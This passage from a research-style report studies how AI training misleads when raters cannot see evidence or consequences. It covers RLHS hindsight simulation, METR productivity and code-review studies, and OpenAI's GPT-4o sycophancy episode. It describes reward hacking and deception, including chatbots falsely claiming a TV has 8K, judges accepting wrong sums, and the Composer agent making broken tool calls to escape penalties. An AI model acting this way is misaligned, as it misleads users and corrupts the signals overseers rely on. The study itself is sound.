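The faults also make the experiment a fairly direct test of what happens when an evaluator can't see the evidence. Training against a reward model that couldn't see the passage produced deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict. The resulting arguments also persuaded people who had the evidence but too little time to use it. However, the agent in Lang and colleagues' installation example could have chosen honest logging, which was better, while the model in the question experiment usually had no way to find the right answer. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether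 a system that could do the work properly would learn to persuade instead.

The programming result is less vulnerable to this objection. The paper disclosed the two-test reward, and most of the problem descriptions reached the model intact. The setup also resembles the invoice example, where a reviewer approves a change because a few ordinary checks pass. But the programming reward was a rule that imitated hurried raters, and the reward models for the question tasks learned from other people's judgements. No model in the three settings was trained on the verdicts of the hurried raters who later judged it.

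### When the evaluator can see the whole problem

Later experiments with AI judges show that an evaluator can be fooled even when it can see all the text. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The model saw each problem in full and could solve 93% of them on its own. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, though only about 20% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

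Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length before it answered. This matters because the gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. If a is the share of correct answers,

acceptance − a = (1 − a) × (false positive rate) − a × (share of right answers rejected).

The gap can never exceed 1 − a. When Zhou let the model reason, it started with 84% of its answers correct, and the gap after training was about 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. This fits Chandna and colleagues' result, since their repaired model could also earn reward by being right.

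But the problem can remain even when the model is able to do the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy climbed to about 73%, then declined while reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Good accuracy at the end of a single training run, like the one in the critique, therefore doesn't rule out a decline with more training.

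The errors that get through can be very simple. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The small model that wrote the answer was able to improve, since training on correct labels raised its accuracy by about five percentage points, but it showed no gain when trained on the judge's verdicts.

### Newer experiments with people

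Experiments with human participants have had more mixed results, and none repeats the original comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. Training that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate, by about 2 percentage points in one comparison and 13 in another. However, the study measured changes in political opinion, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

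Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 people texts about ten political questions. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased how far readers changed their minds (d = 0.30, on much the same scale as Hedges' g). Further training on preferences, using pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). Both stages drew on the same collection of arguments, so there may have been little left to learn.

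In the closest newer experiment, people decided whether short online posts came from a person or an AI system. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave participants a list of features to look for in each post. They used 18,891 comparisons to train one model to write lists that people preferred, and randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to lists from different models or to no list.

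People were right 50.2% of the time with no list and 51.2% with lists from the untrained model. With lists from preference-trained models, they did no worse overall but were still right less than 56% of the time. On AI-written posts, their accuracy was below 45%, about the same as with no list. So preference training didn't help people much, but it also didn't cause the large increase in errors that Wen and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the lists never gave a verdict, so they had no wrong answer to support.

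Shu and colleagues got a better result by changing the training reward to the predicted chance that a reader would make the correct decision. Accuracy rose to 63.8%. That method requires the right answer for every training example, and the reviewer of the invoice page could not have supplied one at the time of the review.

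## How do ratings given at the time compare with what happened later?

Even when nobody knows the right answer at the time of a rating, researchers can record the rating and later compare it with the result. There is little evidence of this kind on long agent episodes. The closest comes from research proposals, programming tasks, code changes and chatbot conversations, where early judgements were often too favourable, though for different reasons.

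### Research ideas before and after the work

Scoring a research proposal is much like rating a segment that stops early, because the reviewer has to guess how the rest will go. In an earlier study, experts scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The ideas from the AI system, which was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored higher. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked such guesses in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having researchers carry out the proposals.

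For the follow-up, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each an idea. Nineteen received an idea from a person and 24 one from the AI system. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, four to five per project, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

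| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before they were carried out and lower on every measure afterwards. Their larger drop was statistically significant on all four measures (p ≤ 0.025), which is good evidence that they lost their lead. The evidence that they ended up worse is weak. When each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is significant. Three of the four become significant if each review counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

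The early reviewers had no results, and some of them assumed good ones. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", then added that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. In Marklund and Van Roy's terms, nearly all of the score came from the reviewer's forecast of what would follow. Reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed the results. They also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, both of which the early reviewers had rarely mentioned.

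Some of the reviewers' early excitement was about planned work that was never done. One AI-generated proposal included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized that choice. Six AI ideas, but no human ideas, had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

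The human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness while the AI ideas' scores fell, which suggests that the early reviewers were not equally optimistic about all untested work. One possible explanation, which Si and colleagues did not test, is that experts have learned what a promising proposal from a person looks like, and an AI system can write one that looks similar but has less substance. If so, experience with human work could make raters overconfident about an agent's work.

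Early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would turn out well. The correlation between scores before and after execution was mostly weak, and for the excitement scores of AI ideas it was moderately negative. Some of the mismatch is noise, because individual effectiveness scores had a standard deviation of about 2, so the average of four reviews could have a standard error of up to one point.

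The study has other limits. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons according to Si and colleagues. Those who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for those who carried out human ideas, although reviewers rated the two groups' code equally. The later result is also partly opinion, since it came from experts who spent about 50 minutes on each review, though they could see whether the method had worked.

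### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can also misjudge work after finishing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task.

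Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction the developers believed they had seen.

The developers had the finished work in front of them when they made the second estimate, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the error. They knew how a task had gone with AI, but they had to imagine how the same task would have gone without it. A hindsight rating has the same weakness if the rater learns what happened but has a poor idea of what the alternative would have produced.

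These figures describe tools from early 2025. METR (2026) later reported on a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial, and 4% less for the new recruits, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers refused to work without AI and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected the most help, and it can't show whether those expectations were right.

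Developers may be wrong about how much AI helps overall but still have some sense of where it helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

This difference matters for training because the choice formula depends only on the gap between two returns. If a rater overvalues all of an agent's work by the same amount, the errors cancel in each comparison. Si and colleagues' reviewers made a more harmful error. They overvalued AI ideas relative to human ones by almost two points on effectiveness, enough to change which ideas they ranked higher.

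METR also surveyed technical workers about their productivity. According to Clawdbytes (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI around March 2026, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR expected a gap like this, since people may use AI on tasks that are easy to automate but less valuable. Encouragingly, the respondents seem to distinguish speed from value. But nobody timed their work, so the survey can't show whether they have become better at judging their own speed.

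### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software, a contributor proposes a change in a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Tests can check a change quickly, but the maintainers will have to keep working with the code after it is merged. METR (2025) found that an agent often got the core of a task right, but none of the 15 pull requests its staff reviewed was ready to merge. The staff estimated that the pull requests would need an average of 42 minutes of human work each.

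In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written the code. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

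That figure already allows for inconsistency among maintainers. METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

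Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, and in those cases the tests had missed a fault that was already present. Maintainers' complaints about style are more like forecasts, since code that is hard to read mostly causes trouble for whoever has to change it later. Tests of the code's current behaviour can't measure that trouble.

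But a maintainer's verdict is still a rating given at the time. The decisions were hypothetical, and METR did not check whether the rejected changes would have caused more trouble than the accepted ones. The study therefore compares a quick check with a better-informed judgement, not with a later outcome. In the invoice example, a maintainer who knew the billing system might have asked what the nightly job was for, but one who didn't could have praised the clean code and merged the change.

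The setup also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. METR does not conclude from the result that agents cannot write acceptable code, and newer models may do better. It is also unclear whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is growing. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year, but most of that trend disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

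Benchmark designers have started to include maintainers' standards in the scoring. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, for which more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building tasks. Their scoring guides cover correct behaviour, code quality and whether a change stays within its intended scope. One check runs the agent's own tests on broken code to see whether they fail, as they should. This would expose tests too weak to catch anything. However, the guides still depend on what maintainers expect to matter later.

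### Users who approve of risky advice

Chatbot users often rate advice before they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for three kinds of distortion that conversations with Claude could cause. In reality distortion, users come to hold false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, the AI's moral judgement replaces their own. In action distortion, they hand over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. An AI model classified each conversation by its potential for distortion and checked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

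The rates of these problems and the approval ratings come from different samples. The main sample contained 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about one in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and one in 6,000 for action distortion. Signs that beliefs had been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), and signs that actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers detected no such cases for value judgements.

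The approval ratings come from 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The table compares the groups with that figure.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Substantially below average |
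| Action | Above average | Substantially below average |

The evidence that people gave low approval to conversations where value judgement distortion had happened therefore comes entirely from the ratings sample. That sample is much less representative of ordinary use, because people choose when to rate a conversation and probably do so more often when it is unusually good or bad.

Changes over time could explain part of the high approval for conversations with distortion potential. The monthly share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Distortion potential also became more common, so conversations with it came disproportionately from months when users gave more positive ratings overall. This could account for at most about four percentage points, the gap between the best month and the overall average. It can't explain the low approval in the two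 groups that showed signs of harm.

A simpler explanation for those low ratings is that Sharma and colleagues often identified value judgement and action distortion by users' expressions of regret, and these users were unsurprisingly less likely to click thumbs up. Users who had come to believe something false usually didn't know it, and they kept giving good ratings. This fits the idea that people rate advice by what they currently believe about it. It doesn't show how often people change their minds after acting on advice, because the researchers did not follow the same users over time.

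This method also detects regret only when a user returns to the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude drafted, 300 come to regret it, and only 30 go back to say so. The method can't distinguish the other 270 from satisfied users, and any thumbs up they gave at the time still counts as approval. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of realized distortion a likely lower bound. The approval rate among detected cases could be biased in the other direction, since someone who comes back angry may be more likely to leave a rating than someone whose message went well.

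Users can have good reason to rate a conversation highly even when it has distortion potential. In one of the paper's invented examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the AI to decide what they should do next. One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and return to their report. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grader classified the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but many people would reasonably prefer it, and might still prefer it a month later.

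That example comes from a test of whether a reward model would score such replies highly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored highest. This selection did not much change the share of replies that supported distortion. So training on a reward model need not reproduce everything that users approve of, although this one did little to reduce such replies.

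### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already trained a model partly on ratings from users. An update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, and made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

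OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

This can happen even if the ratings themselves don't change. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.4 points lower. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

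Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the positive user data more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

Unlike the fault in the invoice page, flattery is visible in the reply itself. A user could notice it and still enjoy it, and one flattering reply may seem harmless when a hundred would not. Other effects that OpenAI mentions, such as encouraging impulsive actions, might become clear only after the user has acted. In this episode, some raters probably didn't mind a visible flaw, and others probably couldn't see what it would lead to.

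OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. It also did not report asking the people who had liked the update whether they still did, so the critics may have been different people. The company said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

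### What the different designs can show

The firmest conclusions here come from random assignment. Si and colleagues' researchers could not pick the ideas that looked easiest, and differences in skill between the two groups should be due only to chance. In Becker and colleagues' trial, random assignment provided a comparison the developers lacked, which was how long similar tasks took without AI. Becker and colleagues could therefore tell that the developers' own reports were wrong. Surveys alone can't establish whether the beliefs people report about their work are true.

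Sharma and colleagues observed far more people than the experiment with 43 researchers did, and those people were making real decisions in their lives. Their observations show that approval and risk can occur together in ordinary use, which the experiment could not show. But people chose which conversations to have, whether to act on the advice and whether to rate it, and any of these choices could have affected the ratings. OpenAI's account makes short-term feedback a plausible cause, but it covers a single release with several changes at once, so the effect of the feedback can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

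This evidence doesn't show whether raters are impatient or just can't see the consequences. Telling the two apart requires two ratings of the same episode from the same person, one before and one after that person learns the consequences. Si and colleagues used new reviewers after the work was done, Becker and colleagues' developers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, and Sharma and colleagues compared different users. *RLHS* comes closer because its participants gave ratings before and after they saw simulated consequences.

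## Does showing raters the consequences improve what a system learns?

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes to fix ratings that come too early by showing raters a simulation of what happens after an interaction before they judge it. In small shopping tasks, chatbots trained this way were far less likely to mislead customers. It is much less clear that the method would work for a coding agent, because the simulator would need facts that the reviewer lacks too.

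### Two ways to value advice

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, then decides what to buy. The value of the advice depends on the customer's decision and how it turns out. The paper defines utility U as the customer's return after the conversation ends, and distinguishes two estimates of it:

foresight value = average U, with the state of the world drawn from the person's belief after the conversation

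hindsight value = average U, with the state of the world drawn from a simulator's model.

Here the state of the world includes the real features of each television. The chatbot can raise the *foresight value* with false claims, because its words change what the person believes. The *hindsight value* comes from a simulator that doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can still influence what the person buys, but not how a given purchase turns out.

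For example, suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that the shop has no 8K televisions, the customer gets 0. If it falsely says that one television has 8K and the customer is 90% sure of the claim, buying looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an on-the-spot rating rewards the lie. An accurate simulator would give the purchase a value of −1. Even a simulator that wrongly showed 8K 30% of the time would give it an average value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still below the 0 for telling the truth, however certain the chatbot sounded.

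The chatbot can exploit the simulator's errors even though, as the researchers correctly conclude, it has no incentive to distort them, since they don't depend on what it tells the user. If the simulator wrongly reports 8K for one particular television 60% of the time, persuading customers to buy it yields an average reward of 0.2, and training will favour doing so. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for raising false hopes as such, but still rewards steering people towards whatever the simulator overrates. The simulator must therefore at least rank good decisions above bad ones.

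The simulation also has to run long enough. The paper proves that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in return between two options is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. This bound shrinks exponentially, but not always quickly. With daily steps, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is still 73 after 30 days, when the largest possible return is 100. After 300 days it is about 5. The theorem has no term for errors in the simulation itself. In the invoice example, a perfect simulation that stopped after a week would show a fast page and no sign of trouble.

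### A shop with hidden features

Each simulated shop in *RLHS* sells three versions of one product, such as a laptop or a refrigerator. Every version has a price and eight features, and the description of each feature is favourable, unfavourable or missing. The chatbot has the full table of prices and features, but the customer can't see the features and sees the prices only in some scenarios. The customer has one absolute requirement and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

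After the conversation, the customer buys one version or leaves. Under standard training, the customer then compares the service from two shops' chatbots. Under hindsight training, the customer compares them after the simulator reports the outcome, such as whether the purchased item has the required feature.

The researchers score the customer's decision separately, by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. In one example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438. Both have 8K, so buying A scores 0.77 and buying C scores 1. Television B costs $1,010, and its description doesn't mention resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended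 C.

In *RLHS*, all the training feedback came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, not people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between the chatbots. For each of three tasks (shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses), it produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and the researchers kept another 1,200 scenarios for testing. The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, small models that were already old when the paper appeared in a conference volume in July 2026.

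The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, trained with a separate reward model, on the shopping task. Ratings are rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Even so, they were almost completely satisfied. Replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model made the results only slightly worse.

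Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after standard training.

To check whether the language model was a fair substitute for people, the researchers gave ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. A majority vote also doesn't show how often individuals disagreed, which matters because developers usually train on individual ratings.

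### What 200 shoppers thought, before and after

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. For each of ten shopping scenarios from the test set, they randomly assigned ten people to a Llama 3 8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten to one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing got no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which was the measure of regret.

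| Average result | Trained on on-the-spot feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the standard chatbot and the hindsight-trained one about equally until they found out what they had bought. Ratings of the standard chatbot then fell by more than a point, while ratings of the hindsight-trained one barely changed. The initial ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005, compared with p = 0.47 for the standard one). A developer with only the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot and could hardly have told which customers the standard one had misled.

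The same people gave both ratings, so the fall suggests that they had failed to foresee the outcome, not that they didn't care about it. But the study made it easy to care, because the consequences arrived within minutes and the second question asked people to take them into account. Participants also had little reason to check a claim that sounded too good, since they received $1.10 for about five minutes' work and bought nothing with their own money.

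A rater who sees the outcome can also remain unaware of a better option. In another of the paper's examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot says that only the $950 model has them, although a $770 model does too. The customer buys the expensive one, for a true utility of 0.81. Its racks do adjust, so learning this would give the customer no reason to complain. The paper calls such limited feedback *partial hindsight* and also tests *oracle hindsight*, in which the rater gets all the information about the outcome. The human study used a chatbot trained with partial hindsight.

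### Hindsight or just more information?

Hindsight may have helped mainly by giving the rater missing facts about the product. Under standard training, the simulated customer judged claims about features without being able to check them, much like the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment that never received the passage. Hindsight revealed whether the most important claim was true. Giving the rater the product table before the rating would have revealed the same thing without simulating the future, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. In this shop, customers mispredict their satisfaction only when they don't know what they are buying, so the paper's problem coincides with partial observability, even though the paper contrasts the two.

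The task also suits simulation unusually well. The customer makes one decision, and a fact in a table determines the outcome. Since luck plays no part, a sensible purchase can't turn out badly, and outcome bias has little chance to distort the second rating. The weak simulator's good result is therefore limited evidence about imperfect simulators in general. It suggests that a small model can usually interpret the relevant facts, but a simulator for the invoice page might not have them. Without some record of the billing department's monthly corrections, it would probably predict a fast page and satisfied customers, as the reviewer did.

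*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some support to this worry. It studied agents that predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. The predictions mostly restated the agent's existing assessment of its options instead of supplying the true outcomes. A rater who sees such a simulation gets a more vivid version of a guess and may trust it too much.

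No independent group appears to have repeated the hindsight experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the chatbots from the same project that had gone through standard training, and found that this training made them more indifferent to the truth. This finding supports the project's account of what goes wrong in standard training, but it isn't a test of whether showing raters the consequences helps.

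### When the simulator has to read the agent's work

The argument for hindsight simulation relies on separating what the AI says from what the person does. A simulator can ignore a chatbot's sales talk and look only at the purchase. With a coding agent, the simulator can ignore the closing summary, but it has to read the code because the code produces the consequences. The agent can therefore cause errors in the simulation by writing code whose faults the simulator tends to miss.

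In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal during training would have taken more than a million hours of processor time, so a second language model predicted each result from the records of 100 real experiments. Training increasingly favoured proposals that the predictor overrated. When the predictor's records stayed fixed, its rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random.

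Selection alone can produce large overestimates. If 100 proposals are all worth nothing and the predictor's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking proposal will seem to be worth about 2.5. Training makes the overestimation worse by generating more proposals like that one.

To correct this, Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the real results to the predictor's records, which largely preserved the quality of its rankings. On held-out tasks with conventional language models, the trained model's proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol reduced it by 6.5, and those from the untrained Qwen model increased it by 7.9. Simulated outcomes can therefore provide useful training, but Lin and colleagues needed real outcomes to keep correcting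 the predictor.

In some tasks, the simulated future should depend on what the AI says. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) rewarded each reply by how well the conversation went afterwards, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user for the next few turns. A clarifying question, which achieves nothing by itself, earns a reward if it leads to a better document. The best trained version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for a model instructed to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with AI help, training for later turns increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

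This method lacks the protection that *RLHS* gets from a simulator that never reads the conversation, since a simulated user who believes a false claim may still believe it at the end. Part of the reward came from comparing the final work with a reference solution, which limits the damage. Another part came from a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, which a false claim could raise.

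### Ninety days of buying vegetables

The closest test on long agent episodes uses an account book instead of a human rater. In Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, an agent buys produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If a restaurant's delivery arrives short, the restaurant may order less in the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by buying the missing items locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

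Each business has two versions that look identical on the first day, but customers react to short deliveries in only one of them. In both versions of one store, the model Grok 4.7 noted that it had no evidence that short deliveries reduced later orders. This was harmless in the version where customers didn't react, but in the other, orders from the affected customers fell to between 11% and 20% of normal. A rater who approved the note in one version would have had much the same reasons to approve it in the other.

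Bansal and colleagues first trained a model on scores for single decisions about ordering onions. Its scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. A large onion order can look sensible on its own and still use up cash and storage space that other products need.

They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on end-of-quarter results. They restored a saved business to a morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model run it to the end of the quarter four times. A run earned a reward if it finished with more profit than the original run from the same morning. The trained and untrained models then each managed a business new to both of them for 12 quarters, with identical instructions.

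The model behaved more steadily after training. It withdrew protection from customers an average of 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and had one quarter with a loss above $10,000 instead of three. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the difference had a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could be anything from about $700 worse to $3,700 better.

Protecting customers was also expensive. The trained model kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, often while cheaper wholesale offers were available. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an instruction limiting stock contributed. The reward also measured only whether weeks of decisions had beaten the earlier run, so the model couldn't tell from it that its wholesale orders were at fault, not its promise to customers.

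Even an accurate outcome can reward the wrong behaviour if the developer scores it badly. In an alternative version, the reward was profit in dollars, and a run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. If one of four runs crashed and the others each lost $20,000, the three that finished scored well above the group's average, so training reinforced them. Some of the runs reinforced this way were long-winded and had nearly crashed themselves. Over the first four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the pass-or-fail reward.

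### Learning from what really happened

Developers can avoid simulators by waiting for real outcomes. This is simplest in forecasting, where the AI's answer normally has no effect on the event. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents search for information, estimate the probability of a future event, and receive a reward once the result is known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on events whose outcomes had since become known substantially improved both accuracy and calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. An agent that changes a company's software is harder to score, because its developer has to know both what happened and what would have happened without the change.

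Companies often run several versions of an advertisement at once, which makes it possible to compare the versions' results. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of Llama 2 on past results from Meta's platform. When two texts had run with the same image and audience, the researchers treated the one with more clicks per view as preferred. In a ten-week randomized trial with about 35,000 advertisers, this model's click rate was 6.7% higher than that of a model trained only to imitate good examples (p = 0.03).

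A click is a real outcome for an advertiser, but for the person clicking it is closer to an on-the-spot rating, since they haven't yet seen the product. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to provide a clear signal. With clicks as the reward, an exaggerated advertisement could score well even if it produced few satisfied buyers.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has applied the idea to a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version of the agent as often as every five hours. In comparative tests with users, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

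The agent also found ways around the reward. Training discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the reward. They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than a fixed benchmark does, which is plausible for faults that users notice quickly.

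Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. The company expects future agents to work for hours between reports, and hopes that users will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That would help them catch faults that appear by the end of the task. But if the invoice agent finished on the tenth of the month, its reward would still arrive about three weeks before the billing correction.

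## Can knowing the outcome mislead a rater?

A reviewer who waited for the billing correction would learn something important about the invoice page, but might also draw the wrong lesson from it. Psychologists have studied two mistakes people make once they know a result. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time, such as marking down a sensible gamble because it lost, even when you know the exact odds. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating how predictable the result was, such as misremembering the odds of that gamble and thinking anyone could have seen the loss coming.

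### The same operation, rated twice

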